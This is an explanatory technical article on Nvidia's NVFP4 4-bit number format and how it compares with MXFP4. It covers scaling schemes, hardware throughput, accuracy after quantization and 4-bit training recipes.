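# NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format

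## How does NVFP4 store numbers in 4 bits, and how does it differ from MXFP4?

NVFP4 is a 4-bit number format for artificial intelligence that Nvidia introduced with its Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs). Each group of 16 values shares a scale factor that multiplies every value in the group. The main alternative is MXFP4, a 4-bit format that several companies standardized in 2023. Developers use both formats to run large models, and increasingly to train them, with less memory and faster arithmetic than 8-bit or 16-bit numbers allow.

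### Matrices, bits and rounding

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Each layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The chip computes each entry in the result as a dot product, multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the products. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

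Training a model means running text through it, measuring the error in its predictions, and working backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. These proposed changes are called gradients. The process repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference, the use of a finished model, only requires running text through it, but the chip must load the model's weights from memory again for every new token. As the AI company Thinking Machines Lab notes in *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* (2026), this loading takes more work as the number of bits per weight grows.

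Computers usually store these numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set a power of two, and the mantissa bits set a position between that power of two and the next. More exponent bits widen the format's range, and more mantissa bits put the values it can represent closer together. FP32, the 32-bit format long standard in computing, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16 also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits. Engineers name shorter formats by this split, so E4M3 is an 8-bit format with 4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits and a sign bit.

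A value with half the bits takes half the memory and half the time to move from memory to the processor. It also takes less energy to move and multiply, according to Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* (2025). A multiplier for shorter numbers is a smaller circuit, so more of them fit on a chip.

Converting numbers to a format with fewer bits, called quantization, rounds each number to the nearest value the format can represent. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the nearest available values to 3.2 are 3 and 4, so it is stored as 3, with an error of −0.2. One error of that size does little harm, but training repeats the rounding across many layers and steps, and the errors can build up.

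### The fifteen values of E2M1

NVFP4 and MXFP4 store their individual values in the same way, as E2M1: a sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. The positive half of the format contains eight values:

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

The sign bit adds the negative numbers. Zero appears twice, as plus and minus zero, so the sixteen codes give fifteen distinct numbers. In *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare them to a ruler with very few marks. The numbers are unevenly spaced, with gaps of 0.5 from 0 to 2, 1 from 2 to 4, and 2 from 4 to 6.

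The conversion divides weights and activations by a scale before rounding them to E2M1, and stores the scale so that the chip can multiply it back in later. Without a scale, many values would fit poorly in E2M1's range of −6 to 6. A matrix whose entries were all smaller than 0.02 would round entirely to zero, and if the entries ran into the hundreds, nearly all of them would become 6, the format's maximum. The usual scale brings the largest number in the group to exactly 6.

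When the largest number in a group is scaled to 6, any number less than one twenty-fourth as large rounds to zero, because it falls below 0.25, the midpoint between 0 and 0.5. With a single scale for a whole matrix, one unusually large entry could turn thousands of small ones into zeros. Scaling in small blocks limits this effect to the entries in the same block as the outlier.

### NVFP4's two levels of scaling

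NVFP4 gives each block of 16 consecutive values its own scale, stored as an 8-bit E4M3 number, and gives the entire tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) one FP32 scale. The tensor scale is needed because E4M3 has a limited range, with positive values from about 0.002 to 448. Without it, a tensor whose largest entry is 0.001 would need block scales no larger than 0.00017, and E4M3 would round them all to zero. NVFP4 first rescales the whole tensor by the FP32 number so that the block scales fall within E4M3's range.

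*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang, Chrzanowski and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) gives the full procedure, shown below in slightly simplified notation.

1. Find the largest magnitude in the whole tensor, max(tensor), and compute the tensor scale S = (6 × 448) ÷ max(tensor). The 6 is the largest E2M1 value and the 448 the largest E4M3 value, so the block that contains the tensor's biggest entry gets a block scale of exactly 448. Store 1/S in FP32.
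2. For each block of 16, find the largest magnitude, max(block), and compute the block scale s = max(block) ÷ 6 × S. Round s to the nearest E4M3 number and store it.
3. Multiply each value x in the block by S ÷ s, using the rounded s, and round the result to the nearest E2M1 value q. Store q in 4 bits.

To recover an approximation of the original number, the chip computes q × s ÷ S. Step 3 uses the rounded block scale instead of the ideal one because decoding also uses the rounded scale. If encoding and decoding used different scales, every value in the block would come back slightly too large or too small, which Agrusa and colleagues warn can hurt the model's accuracy.

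The tensor scale slows conversion because the chip must read the tensor from memory twice, first to find its largest entry and then to convert it. Agrusa and colleagues suggest that a scale per row, or per some other smaller piece of the tensor, could avoid the second read.

The chip does not need to unpack the 4-bit values into longer numbers before it multiplies them. Blackwell's Tensor Cores, the units that carry out matrix multiplication, take the 4-bit values and the 8-bit block scales as they are. Consider a dot product between two long lists, x and y. The hardware cuts both into blocks of 16, and since all the values in a block share one scale, the scales can come out of the sum:

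contribution of one block = s(x) × s(y) × (q₁(x)·q₁(y) + q₂(x)·q₂(y) + … + q₁₆(x)·q₁₆(y))

The Tensor Core multiplies the 16 pairs, adds the products, applies the two block scales once, and adds the result to a running total. A dot product over 4,096 pairs contains 256 such blocks. After the matrix multiplication, one more multiplication applies the two tensor scales to the output. Only the input values are 4-bit. The running total has higher precision, and the final dot product is an FP32 number.

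The blocks must lie along the dimension that the dot product sums over, since otherwise the scale would change from one pair of numbers to the next and could not be factored out of the sum. Nvidia's programming guide *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* describes the operation in a general form, with a block length of either 16 or 32. MXFP4 uses the length of 32.

### The MXFP4 design

MXFP4 is one of the "microscaling" (MX) formats. Microsoft announced in *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* that it had formed an alliance with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm to create and standardize 6-bit and 4-bit data types. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data center hardware, published the specification in 2023. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first open standard for such formats. In June 2026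 the Khronos Group, which maintains open graphics and computing standards, approved *SPV_EXT_ocp_microscaling_types*, an extension that adds the MX data types to its intermediate language for GPU programs. The extension's contributors came from Arm, Imagination Technologies, AMD, Nvidia and Google.

NVFP4 is Nvidia's variation on this design. Bita Darvish Rouhani and Eric Chung, who are listed first and last on the 2023 MX paper, also contributed to Nvidia's 2025 pretraining paper.

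| | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual values | E2M1, 4 bits | E2M1, 4 bits |
| Values per block | 16 | 32 |
| Block scale | E4M3, 8 bits | E8M0, 8 bits |
| Scale per tensor | FP32 | none |
| Bits per value | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Origin | Nvidia | Open Compute Project standard |

MXFP4's block scale, E8M0, uses all 8 of its bits for the exponent, so it can represent only powers of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. This range is wide enough that MXFP4 needs neither a tensor scale nor a search for the tensor's largest entry. In their introduction to NVFP4, Nvidia's engineers recommend E8M0 where simplicity matters most and consider it adequate for tensors that are less sensitive to the scale's precision.

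An NVFP4 block holds 16 values of 4 bits and one scale of 8 bits, so each value takes (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits. An MXFP4 block holds 32 values, so each takes (32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits. Both formats use 8-bit block scales, so the quarter-bit difference comes entirely from NVFP4's shorter blocks. NVFP4 also adds a 32-bit scale for each tensor, but this is negligible because a single tensor can have millions of values. If all the weights in a 100-billion-weight model were quantized, they would take about 56 gigabytes in NVFP4 and 53 in MXFP4, compared with 200 in BF16.

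### A block converted both ways

For example, a block might hold 2.2, 0.8, 0.2 and a largest value of 3.4. If the largest entry in the tensor is 6 × 448 = 2,688, NVFP4's tensor scale is 1 and the ideal block scale is 3.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.567.

MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, and the nearest ones on either side of the ideal scale are 0.5 and 1. Nvidia rounds up, so the scale is 1 and each value is rounded directly to the nearest E2M1 value. The 3.4 becomes 3, the 2.2 becomes 2, the 0.8 becomes 1, and the 0.2 becomes 0.

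The nearby E4M3 values are 0.5, 0.5625 and 0.625, and NVFP4 uses 0.5625. Dividing the block by that scale gives about 6.04, 3.91, 1.42 and 0.36. The nearest E2M1 values are 6, 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and multiplying them by 0.5625 gives the numbers in the last column.

| Original | MXFP4, scale rounded up to 1 | MXFP4, scale rounded down to 0.5 | NVFP4, scale 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.38 |
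| 2.2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The example algorithm from Rouhani and colleagues rounds the scale down, though the standard permits either choice. With a scale of 0.5, the largest value becomes 6.8. This exceeds the 4-bit format's maximum of 6, so the conversion clamps it to 6, and it comes back as 3. The smaller values are more accurate than they were with the scale rounded up, and 0.2 is more accurate than it is in NVFP4. Across all four values, NVFP4's typical error (the root mean square) is still much smaller, at about 0.05, compared with 0.23 for MXFP4 with the scale rounded down and 0.26 with it rounded up.

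Nvidia rounds up because clamping affects the largest values in each block, and its engineers had seen this disrupt training in MXFP8, the 8-bit member of the MX family. But rounding up can leave some of the 4-bit values unused. Agrusa and colleagues describe the worst case, a block whose largest value is just over 3. The ideal scale is then just over 0.5, which rounds up to 1, and the largest value rounds to 3. Nothing in the block can reach 4 or 6, positive or negative, so four of the fifteen values go unused. The ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero magnitudes falls from 12 (6 to 0.5) to 6 (3 to 0.5). In doublings, the unit used in the Nvidia paper, that is a drop from 3.58 to 2.58.

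How many of the 4-bit values a block can use depends on where its largest value falls after scaling. Dividing by a rounded-up power of two always puts that value between 3 and 6. Below 3.5 it rounds to 3, and the block cannot use 4 or 6, which is what happened to the 3.4 above. Between 3.5 and 5 it rounds to 4, and the block cannot use 6. Above 5 the block can use every value. Rounding the scale up can also make more small values round to zero. In the worst case, a value must be at least a twelfth of the largest in its block to avoid this, whereas with a perfectly fitted scale a twenty-fourth is enough. The 0.2 in the example is a seventeenth of 3.4, so MXFP4 with the scale rounded up rounds it to zero and NVFP4 keeps it.

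E4M3 has eight steps between one power of two and the next, so within its normal range, an NVFP4 block scale is never more than about 6 percent away from the ideal. A power-of-two scale that is always rounded up can be nearly twice the ideal. The largest value in each NVFP4 block is scaled to 6 or very near it, so it keeps roughly the precision of the 8-bit scale. One value in 16, or 6.25 percent of the tensor, therefore has close to FP8 precision.

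In *Efficiently Serving NVFP4 Models on AMD Instinct MI350X/MI355X Accelerators* (2026), Zeng, Bao and colleagues at AMD converted NVFP4 weights from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, to MXFP4. The conversion errors spread somewhat more widely than the original NVFP4 rounding errors, but they centered on zero and so did not push the weights in any one direction. In the outputs of the matrix multiplications, the ratio of signal to rounding noise fell by about 3.6 decibels, or a little more than twice the noise. That figure includes error from both roundings, so it overstates the gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 when each starts from the original weights. Nvidia also found that training in MXFP4 ended with a larger loss gap than training in NVFP4.

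### Peak rates and supporting hardware

A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it can perform in a given format. According to Agrusa and colleagues, NVFP4 and MXFP4 both have a peak of 4 times the BF16 rate on Nvidia's GB200, a module that combines Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor. On the later GB300, this rises to 6 times, while MXFP8 stays at twice the BF16 rate. Thinking Machines Lab puts the GB300's peaks at 15 petaFLOP per second for NVFP4, 5 for MXFP8 and 2.5 for BF16, where a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations.

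NVFP4 has no speed advantage over MXFP4 on these chips. It is more accurate, but it uses an extra quarter of a bit per value and needs a tensor scale. Real workloads do not reach the peak rate in either format. Huang and colleagues point out that the chip has to quantize activations just before each multiplication, and that doing so in a separate step adds a round trip to memory, which can reduce the speedup unless programmers merge the two steps. Measured training speedups have been much smaller than the ratios of peak rates.

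| Chip | 4-bit format | 4-bit peak | 8-bit peak | BF16 peak | 4-bit relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 (per GPU) | NVFP4, MXFP4 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 6× |
| Nvidia Rubin | NVFP4 | 35 | 17.5 | 4 | 8.75× |
| AMD MI355X | MXFP4 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 4× |
| AMD MI455X | MXFP4 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 5 | 8× |

*Peak rates in petaFLOP per second, without sparsity.*

Rubin is the generation after Blackwell and is already on sale. In its specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOP per second per GPU for NVFP4 inference, but this "sparse" figure assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications in which one of the numbers is zero. The 35 in the table is the "dense" rate that Nvidia quotes for training, which is comparable with the other rows. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, has FP8 arithmetic but no 4-bit floating point. Consumer Blackwell cards such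 as the RTX 5090 also have native 4-bit support.

AMD's MI350X and MI355X multiply numbers directly in MXFP4, the open standard, but have no circuits for NVFP4, as Zeng and colleagues explain. To run an NVFP4 model on these chips, users can convert its weights to MXFP4 or emulate NVFP4 by expanding the weights to BF16, which loses the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. The MI355X rates for MXFP4 and BF16 in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, and the 8-bit rate is derived from AMD's statement that the MI455X is four times as fast in MXFP8.

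With the MI455X, AMD has moved much closer to Nvidia's design. AMD's white paper on its CDNA 5 architecture (2026) describes MXFP4 with blocks of either 16 or 32 values and a new fractional scale, which AMD says makes 4-bit training practical. The analysis site xpu.pub (2026) also considers the change a gain in effective precision. A block of 16 with an 8-bit scale takes 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4.

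AMD stores its scales in E5M3, whereas NVFP4 uses E4M3. *Introducing AMD CDNA 5 and the AMD Helios Rackscale Solution* (2026) explains the choice. A scale is never negative, so the sign bit in E4M3 is unused, and AMD makes it a fifth exponent bit to widen the range. Both formats have the same number of mantissa bits, so the MI455X should in principle be able to hold NVFP4's block scales without rounding them again. However, the comparison in Tom's Hardware gives no NVFP4 rate for the chip.

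## How well do finished models run in NVFP4?

A developer can convert a finished BF16 or FP8 model to NVFP4 by rounding its numbers, and can then train it a little more to recover lost accuracy. Large models usually keep about 99 percent of their benchmark scores, and small ones lose more. The model shrinks to about a third of its BF16 size, but the speedup ranges from almost none to about four times.

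### Two ways to convert a model

Post-training quantization (PTQ) involves no further training. The developer runs a small set of sample inputs, called calibration data, through the model to measure how large its activations become, then uses the results to choose the scales. The simplest and usual rule is to scale the largest magnitude to the format's maximum. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ, also adjust the weights. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and changes the remaining columns to offset the error so far.

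Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) starts from a model that has already gone through PTQ. The original model is the "teacher" and the 4-bit copy is the "student". Both process the same text, and at each position both give a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p_teacher(y) × log(p_teacher(y) ÷ p_student(y))

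The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary and is zero when the two models' outputs match exactly. The student computes with rounded numbers throughout, so training compensates for the rounding.

An older method, quantization-aware training (QAT), trains the rounded model to predict the correct next token, without a teacher. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared it with QAD at Nvidia on Llama Nemotron Super V1, a model with 49 billion parameters. After QAT, the prediction error on held-out text was the same as the original's, at 0.408. But QAT had in effect produced a different model, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.311, compared with 0.004 after QAD.

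This matters most for models refined with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. In BF16, AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, scored 63.5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It scored 58.7 after PTQ, 46.1 after QAT and 62.0 after QAD.

QAD takes much more compute than PTQ. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that for Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, PTQ took about 27 GPU-hours for each candidate version, and every 100 steps of QAD took 1,024. Nvidia released a version with 200 steps of QAD. QAD is still small next to pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens. The models that Xin and colleagues tested needed between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens for QAD.

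### What stays in higher precision

An "NVFP4 model" usually mixes several formats. Nemotron 3.5 Super is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its weights are in many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few experts process any given token. It also has Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of attending to every earlier token.

| Part of Nemotron 3.5 Super | Format |
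|---|---|
| Experts | NVFP4 |
| Attention projections, Mamba linear layers, output layer | FP8 |
| Stored attention data for earlier tokens (the KV cache) | FP8 |
| Token embeddings, vision encoder | BF16 |
| Router that chooses the experts | FP32 |

The released model averages 4.82 bits per weight. Its formats follow a recipe defined in advance, but Nvidia also explored an automated search that estimated how much rounding each part would disturb the model's output. The output layer accounted for nearly half of the estimated sensitivity to NVFP4, while the experts, which hold most of the weights, were comparatively insensitive. In tests, a 4-bit output layer did not lower accuracy, but it affected whether the model stopped or continued, so Nvidia recommends at least FP8 for that layer to keep answers from growing longer.

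### Accuracy after conversion

In its June 2025 introduction to the format, Nvidia used PTQ to convert DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, from FP8 to NVFP4 and reported losses of 1 percent or less on key language tasks. The NVFP4 version scored 2 percent higher on AIME 2024, one of the seven evaluations, but that gain is probably noise because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

Later tests support the claim for large models but not for small ones. In *Accelerating large language models with NVFP4 quantization* (2026), the software company Red Hat measured recovery, the converted model's score as a percentage of the original's. Models with 70 to 235 billion parameters recovered about 99 percent, those with around 30 billion 97 to 99 percent, and those with 7 to 14 billion about 95 to 98 percent.

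The most detailed outside study is *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers quantized the weights and activations of Llama and Qwen models, then averaged their scores on four tests of knowledge, school mathematics and language understanding. The team came from universities, Yandex and Red Hat, and Nvidia was among its funders. Two members also wrote the Red Hat post, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

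| Model | NVFP4 recovery | MXFP4 recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 94.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 94.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 99.8% | 91.8% |

*Recovery relative to 16-bit models, with plain rounding to the nearest value. B = billion parameters.*

NVFP4 beat MXFP4 on every model. Model size only partly explains how much of its score a model kept, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen kept far more than the Llama of the same size. In a separate simulation with that Llama model, the loss was largest in school mathematics, where the score fell from 85.1 to 78.4. The best post-training quantization (PTQ) method raised average recovery from 94.7 to 96.1 percent, still well short of the 99.6 percent that FP8 achieved with plain rounding.

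The same simulation included 4-bit integers with a 16-bit scale for every 32 values, which take 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4. When Egiazarian and colleagues added a rotation, a reversible transformation that spreads unusually large values across a block, the integers recovered 94.7 percent, no worse than plain NVFP4. Rotation also helped MXFP4, but it made plain NVFP4 slightly worse because blocks of 16 already confine such values well.

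Harder reasoning tests can reveal losses that an average over easier tests would mostly hide. When Xin and colleagues applied PTQ to all the matrix multiplication layers of the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super V1, its AIME 2025 score fell from 46.0 to 32.3, while its instruction-following score barely changed. QAD restored the AIME score to 45.6.

The October 2026 results for the Nemotron 3.5 family cover a wider range of work. Lightning, the smaller model, has 30 billion parameters and uses 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. When Super runs on Blackwell, its experts use 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights.

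| Test | Lightning, BF16 | Lightning, NVFP4 | Super, BF16 | Super, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.20 | 52.20 | 71.10 | 71.07 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 24.44 | 22.05 | 60.67 | 62.78 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 17.19 | 19.09 | 49.98 | 55.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 76.45 | 75.38 | 89.52 | 89.90 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 52.38 | 50.00 | 68.62 | 67.69 |
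| MMLU-ProX (knowledge in many languages) | not listed | not listed | 76.91 | 73.76 |
| Median recovery, all tests | | 99.24% | | 99.62% |

Some of these differences are surely noise. Rounding is unlikely to have made Super almost 6 points better at professional work, and Terminal-Bench moved in opposite directions for the two models. But the multilingual loss looks real. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, every 4-bit version of Super with a reported MMLU-ProX score did 1.8 to 4.2 points worse than its BF16 baseline. Super also lost about 3 points on MRCR-128k, a test of telling similar passages apart in very long texts. That loss was more than three times its standard error and remained when Nvidia kept the attention projections that produce queries, keys and values in BF16.

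A converted model can also cost more to run if its answers are longer. Nvidia found that the NVFP4 version of Super produced only 0.44 percent more text than the original. That figure excludes Terminal-Bench runs that never finished, some of which reached about 700,000 tokens. With those runs included, the increase is 2.99 percent.

### Rounding error near the top of each block

Most of the accuracy loss may come from a small part of the 4-bit range. E2M1 has no value between 4 and 6, so rounding a number that scales to 5 changes it by 1, a sixth of the largest value in its block. In *Four Over Six*, Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by simulating NVFP4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the block scales in high precision made little difference, while keeping the individual values in high precision removed the loss. They then rounded only values above a chosen threshold and found that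 rounding values near 5 caused the most loss.

Their method tries two scales for each block. One brings the largest value to 6, as usual, and the other brings it to 4, which gives up the 6 but leaves the remaining values more evenly spaced. Cook and colleagues illustrate this with a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40:

- With the largest value scaled to 6, the block scale is 40 ÷ 6, which rounds to 6.5 in E4M3. The 30 becomes 4.62, rounds to 4, and comes back as 26.
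- With the largest value scaled to 4, the block scale is 10. The four numbers become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all of them come back exactly.

The usual scale works better for a block containing 15, 30, 120 and 180, which it reproduces exactly. The method therefore quantizes every block both ways and keeps the version with the smaller mean squared error. This adds less than 2 percent to quantization time for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

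The improvement from Four Over Six is modest and does not appear in every model. Cook and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the WikiText-2 dataset, Llama 3 8B scored 7.54 in BF16, 8.43 in ordinary NVFP4 and 8.30 with Four Over Six. For Qwen3 1.7B, the method raised perplexity from 23.06 to 23.60.

Nvidia later compared three ways of choosing the weight scales for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Searching many possible scales for the one with the smallest error gave 100.06 percent recovery, compared with 98.58 percent for the usual rule and 98.15 percent for a search restricted to the Four Over Six choices. Nvidia adopted the wider search. The gap between the other two methods is small enough to be chance.

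### Memory savings and speed

According to Nvidia's June 2025 post, NVFP4 takes about 3.5 times less memory than FP16, a 16-bit format, and 1.8 times less than FP8. These figures follow almost directly from NVFP4's 4.5 bits per value. Real models save slightly less because some parts stay in higher precision. Nemotron 3.5 Super takes 75 gigabytes, about 3.3 times less than it would in BF16. *Developing Nemotron 3.5 Lightning NVFP4 with QAD Using NVIDIA Model Optimizer* (Nvidia, 2026) reports that Lightning shrank from 66 to 22 gigabytes.

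The KV cache takes up memory as well as the model's weights, and it grows with the length of the text. Storing it in NVFP4 would make it 44 percent smaller than in FP8. Nvidia found similar accuracy with both formats, at 99.36 and 99.52 percent median recovery, but it released Super with an FP8 cache for runtime efficiency and software support.

Speed is much less predictable. On Nvidia's B200 GPU, whose peak 4-bit rate is four times its 16-bit rate, Egiazarian and colleagues ran a single layer up to 3.6 times faster than in 16 bits. All of Llama-3.3-70B in MXFP4 ran at most 2.2 times faster than in BF16 and 1.3 times faster than in FP8. NVFP4 was somewhat slower, because their MXFP4 multiplication had up to 15 percent higher throughput. On the consumer RTX 5090, the whole-model speedup was nearly 4 times.

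Those gains require large batches, in which the chip processes many requests together. With small batches, the same software gave little or no improvement, because the chip spends most of its time loading weights, which 4-bit activations don't speed up. Rounding only the weights worked better, with about 20 percent less delay than FP8. Nvidia also rounded only the weights for Lightning, which it designed partly for local use.

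Nvidia measured 2.43 times the throughput of BF16 for Super on a simulated 20-turn agent task, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second. Its "up to 4x" claim for Lightning is a best case.

### Attention in 4 bits

Attention is harder to speed up than the model's other layers. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, and collects them in matrices Q, K and V. It then calculates:

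S = QKᵀ ÷ √d, P = softmax(S), output = PV

Here d is the length of each query. The softmax takes the exponential of every score in S and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, which turns the scores into probabilities. Four-bit arithmetic speeds up the two matrix products but not the exponentials between them. The chip must also convert P to 4 bits before it can start the second product.

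*MpFA* (2026) measured this effect in a version that used NVFP4 for the first matrix product and FP8 for the second. The softmax stage took 595 clock cycles, or 48 percent of the total. The exponentials alone took 417 cycles, more than the 384 for both matrix products.

NVFP4 also has trouble with the probabilities themselves, because with thousands of tokens, most are too small for its E4M3 block scales to represent. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) simulated attention over 4,096 tokens and found that more than 99 percent of the block scales rounded to zero. An extra scaling factor fixed this, but in a real attention program it adds work at the slowest point. MXFP4's power-of-two scales have enough range without the extra factor.

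Hu therefore used NVFP4 for Q and K and MXFP4 for P and V, and replaced most of the exponentials with a shortcut that converts a score almost directly to a 4-bit value. On a GB200, attention ran up to 2.13 times faster than in BF16, not counting the time to convert Q, K and V. An existing version that used NVFP4 throughout ran at only 0.69 to 0.98 times the BF16 speed in tests with real model dimensions.

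The faster version was less accurate. On random inputs, its output had a cosine similarity of 0.944 to the BF16 result (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.990 for a published version that used FP8 for P and V. Accuracy still stayed at 88.5 percent in one image classification test. Errors built up more in video generation, where similarity to the BF16 output fell to 0.85 after 20 steps with a 14-billion-parameter model. *Attn-QAT*, a 2026 conference paper, calls attention the main obstacle to running a model entirely in 4 bits.

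### Formats in released models

Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models in NVFP4, and Red Hat has released NVFP4 versions of other companies' open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, instead store their expert weights in MXFP4.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes using MXFP4 for expert weights and for part of the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. DeepSeek used QAT during post-training, so the model adapted to the rounding before release. During reinforcement learning, the model generated its practice answers with the same 4-bit weights it uses in deployment.

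## Can large models be trained in NVFP4?

Nvidia has pretrained a 550-billion-parameter language model mostly in NVFP4, and its loss stayed close to that of short comparison runs in BF16. But the large published runs all keep some layers in higher precision, and smaller models have diverged when every layer used 4 bits. Reinforcement learning in NVFP4 is newer and less reliable.

### Why training is harder than inference

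During inference, a linear layer performs one matrix multiplication, activations times weights. Training adds two more. One multiplies the gradients from the next layer by the weights to get the gradients for the previous layer. The other multiplies the gradients by the activations to determine how each weight should change. To run all three at 4-bit speed, the chip has to round both inputs of each multiplication to 4 bits, including the gradients.

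Random rounding errors do limited harm in the backward pass because, as Thinking Machines Lab explains, each weight update averages over many tokens and errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Biased errors, which keep going in the same direction, do not cancel and can compound across layers and training steps. Suppose one entry in the gradients scales to 0.2 for every token in a batch. Rounding to the nearest E2M1 value gives 0 each time, so that entry adds nothing to the update.

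### Nvidia's 2025 recipe

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four techniques to limit these errors. The simplest is to leave about 15 percent of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the network. A model with 1.2 billion parameters diverged early in training when every linear layer used NVFP4 with plain rounding. It converged when the last four blocks of layers stayed in BF16, but keeping the first four in BF16 instead did not help. The last layers also tended to have the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients.

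Nvidia's recipe also gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, instead of one for every 16 weights. Blocks follow the direction of the dot product, which changes in the backward pass because that pass uses the transposed weight matrix. With ordinary blocks of 16, a weight would therefore belong to different blocks in the two passes, and their scales could round it to two different values. The gradients would then be computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. A square block contains the same weights in both passes, so its scale works for both. However, one scale fits 256 weights less closely than it fits 16. Activations and gradients keep the ordinary blocks.

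To spread out outliers, the recipe applies a rotation called a Hadamard transform, which replaces values with sums and differences of one another. For four values, it multiplies by this matrix:

½ × [1 1 1 1; 1 −1 1 −1; 1 1 −1 −1; 1 −1 −1 1]

A Hadamard transform turns the list 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which has no outlier and can be stored in E2M1. Applying the transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication does not change the result, because H and Hᵀ cancel: (AH)(HᵀB) = AB.

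The same transform would turn 4, 4, 4, 4 back into 8, 0, 0, 0, so it can also create an outlier. Nvidia therefore flips the signs of some values at random beforehand, so that a pattern in the data is unlikely to line up with the matrix. The recipe uses 16 × 16 transforms only in the multiplication that computes weight gradients. Transforming the weights would bring back the mismatch between the two passes. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, transforms in the other two multiplications also made the loss worse.

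The remaining technique, stochastic rounding, removes the bias from gradients. It rounds 2.3 to 2 with probability 0.7 and to 3 with probability 0.3, so the average is still 2.3. Individual results are less accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.21 for 2.3, compared with 0.09 for always rounding to 2. This loss of accuracy is worthwhile for gradients, where errors average out, but not elsewhere. When Nvidia applied stochastic rounding to the small model's weights or activations, training diverged.

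### The 12-billion-parameter run

Nvidia tested the full recipe on a 12-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention layers. It trained the model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. For the first 8 trillion tokens, the NVFP4 model's loss, or average prediction error, stayed less than 1 percent above the FP8 model's. Over the last 2 trillion, Nvidia gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5 percent.

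| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| Multilingual average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Both coding scores fell, while the other differences went in both directions. Nvidia suspects noise, because the MBPP+ score dropped at the last checkpoint. That may be right, but one run per format is too few to tell. Nvidia tested both models in BF16, so the scores reflect the effect of 4-bit training without any loss from 4-bit inference.

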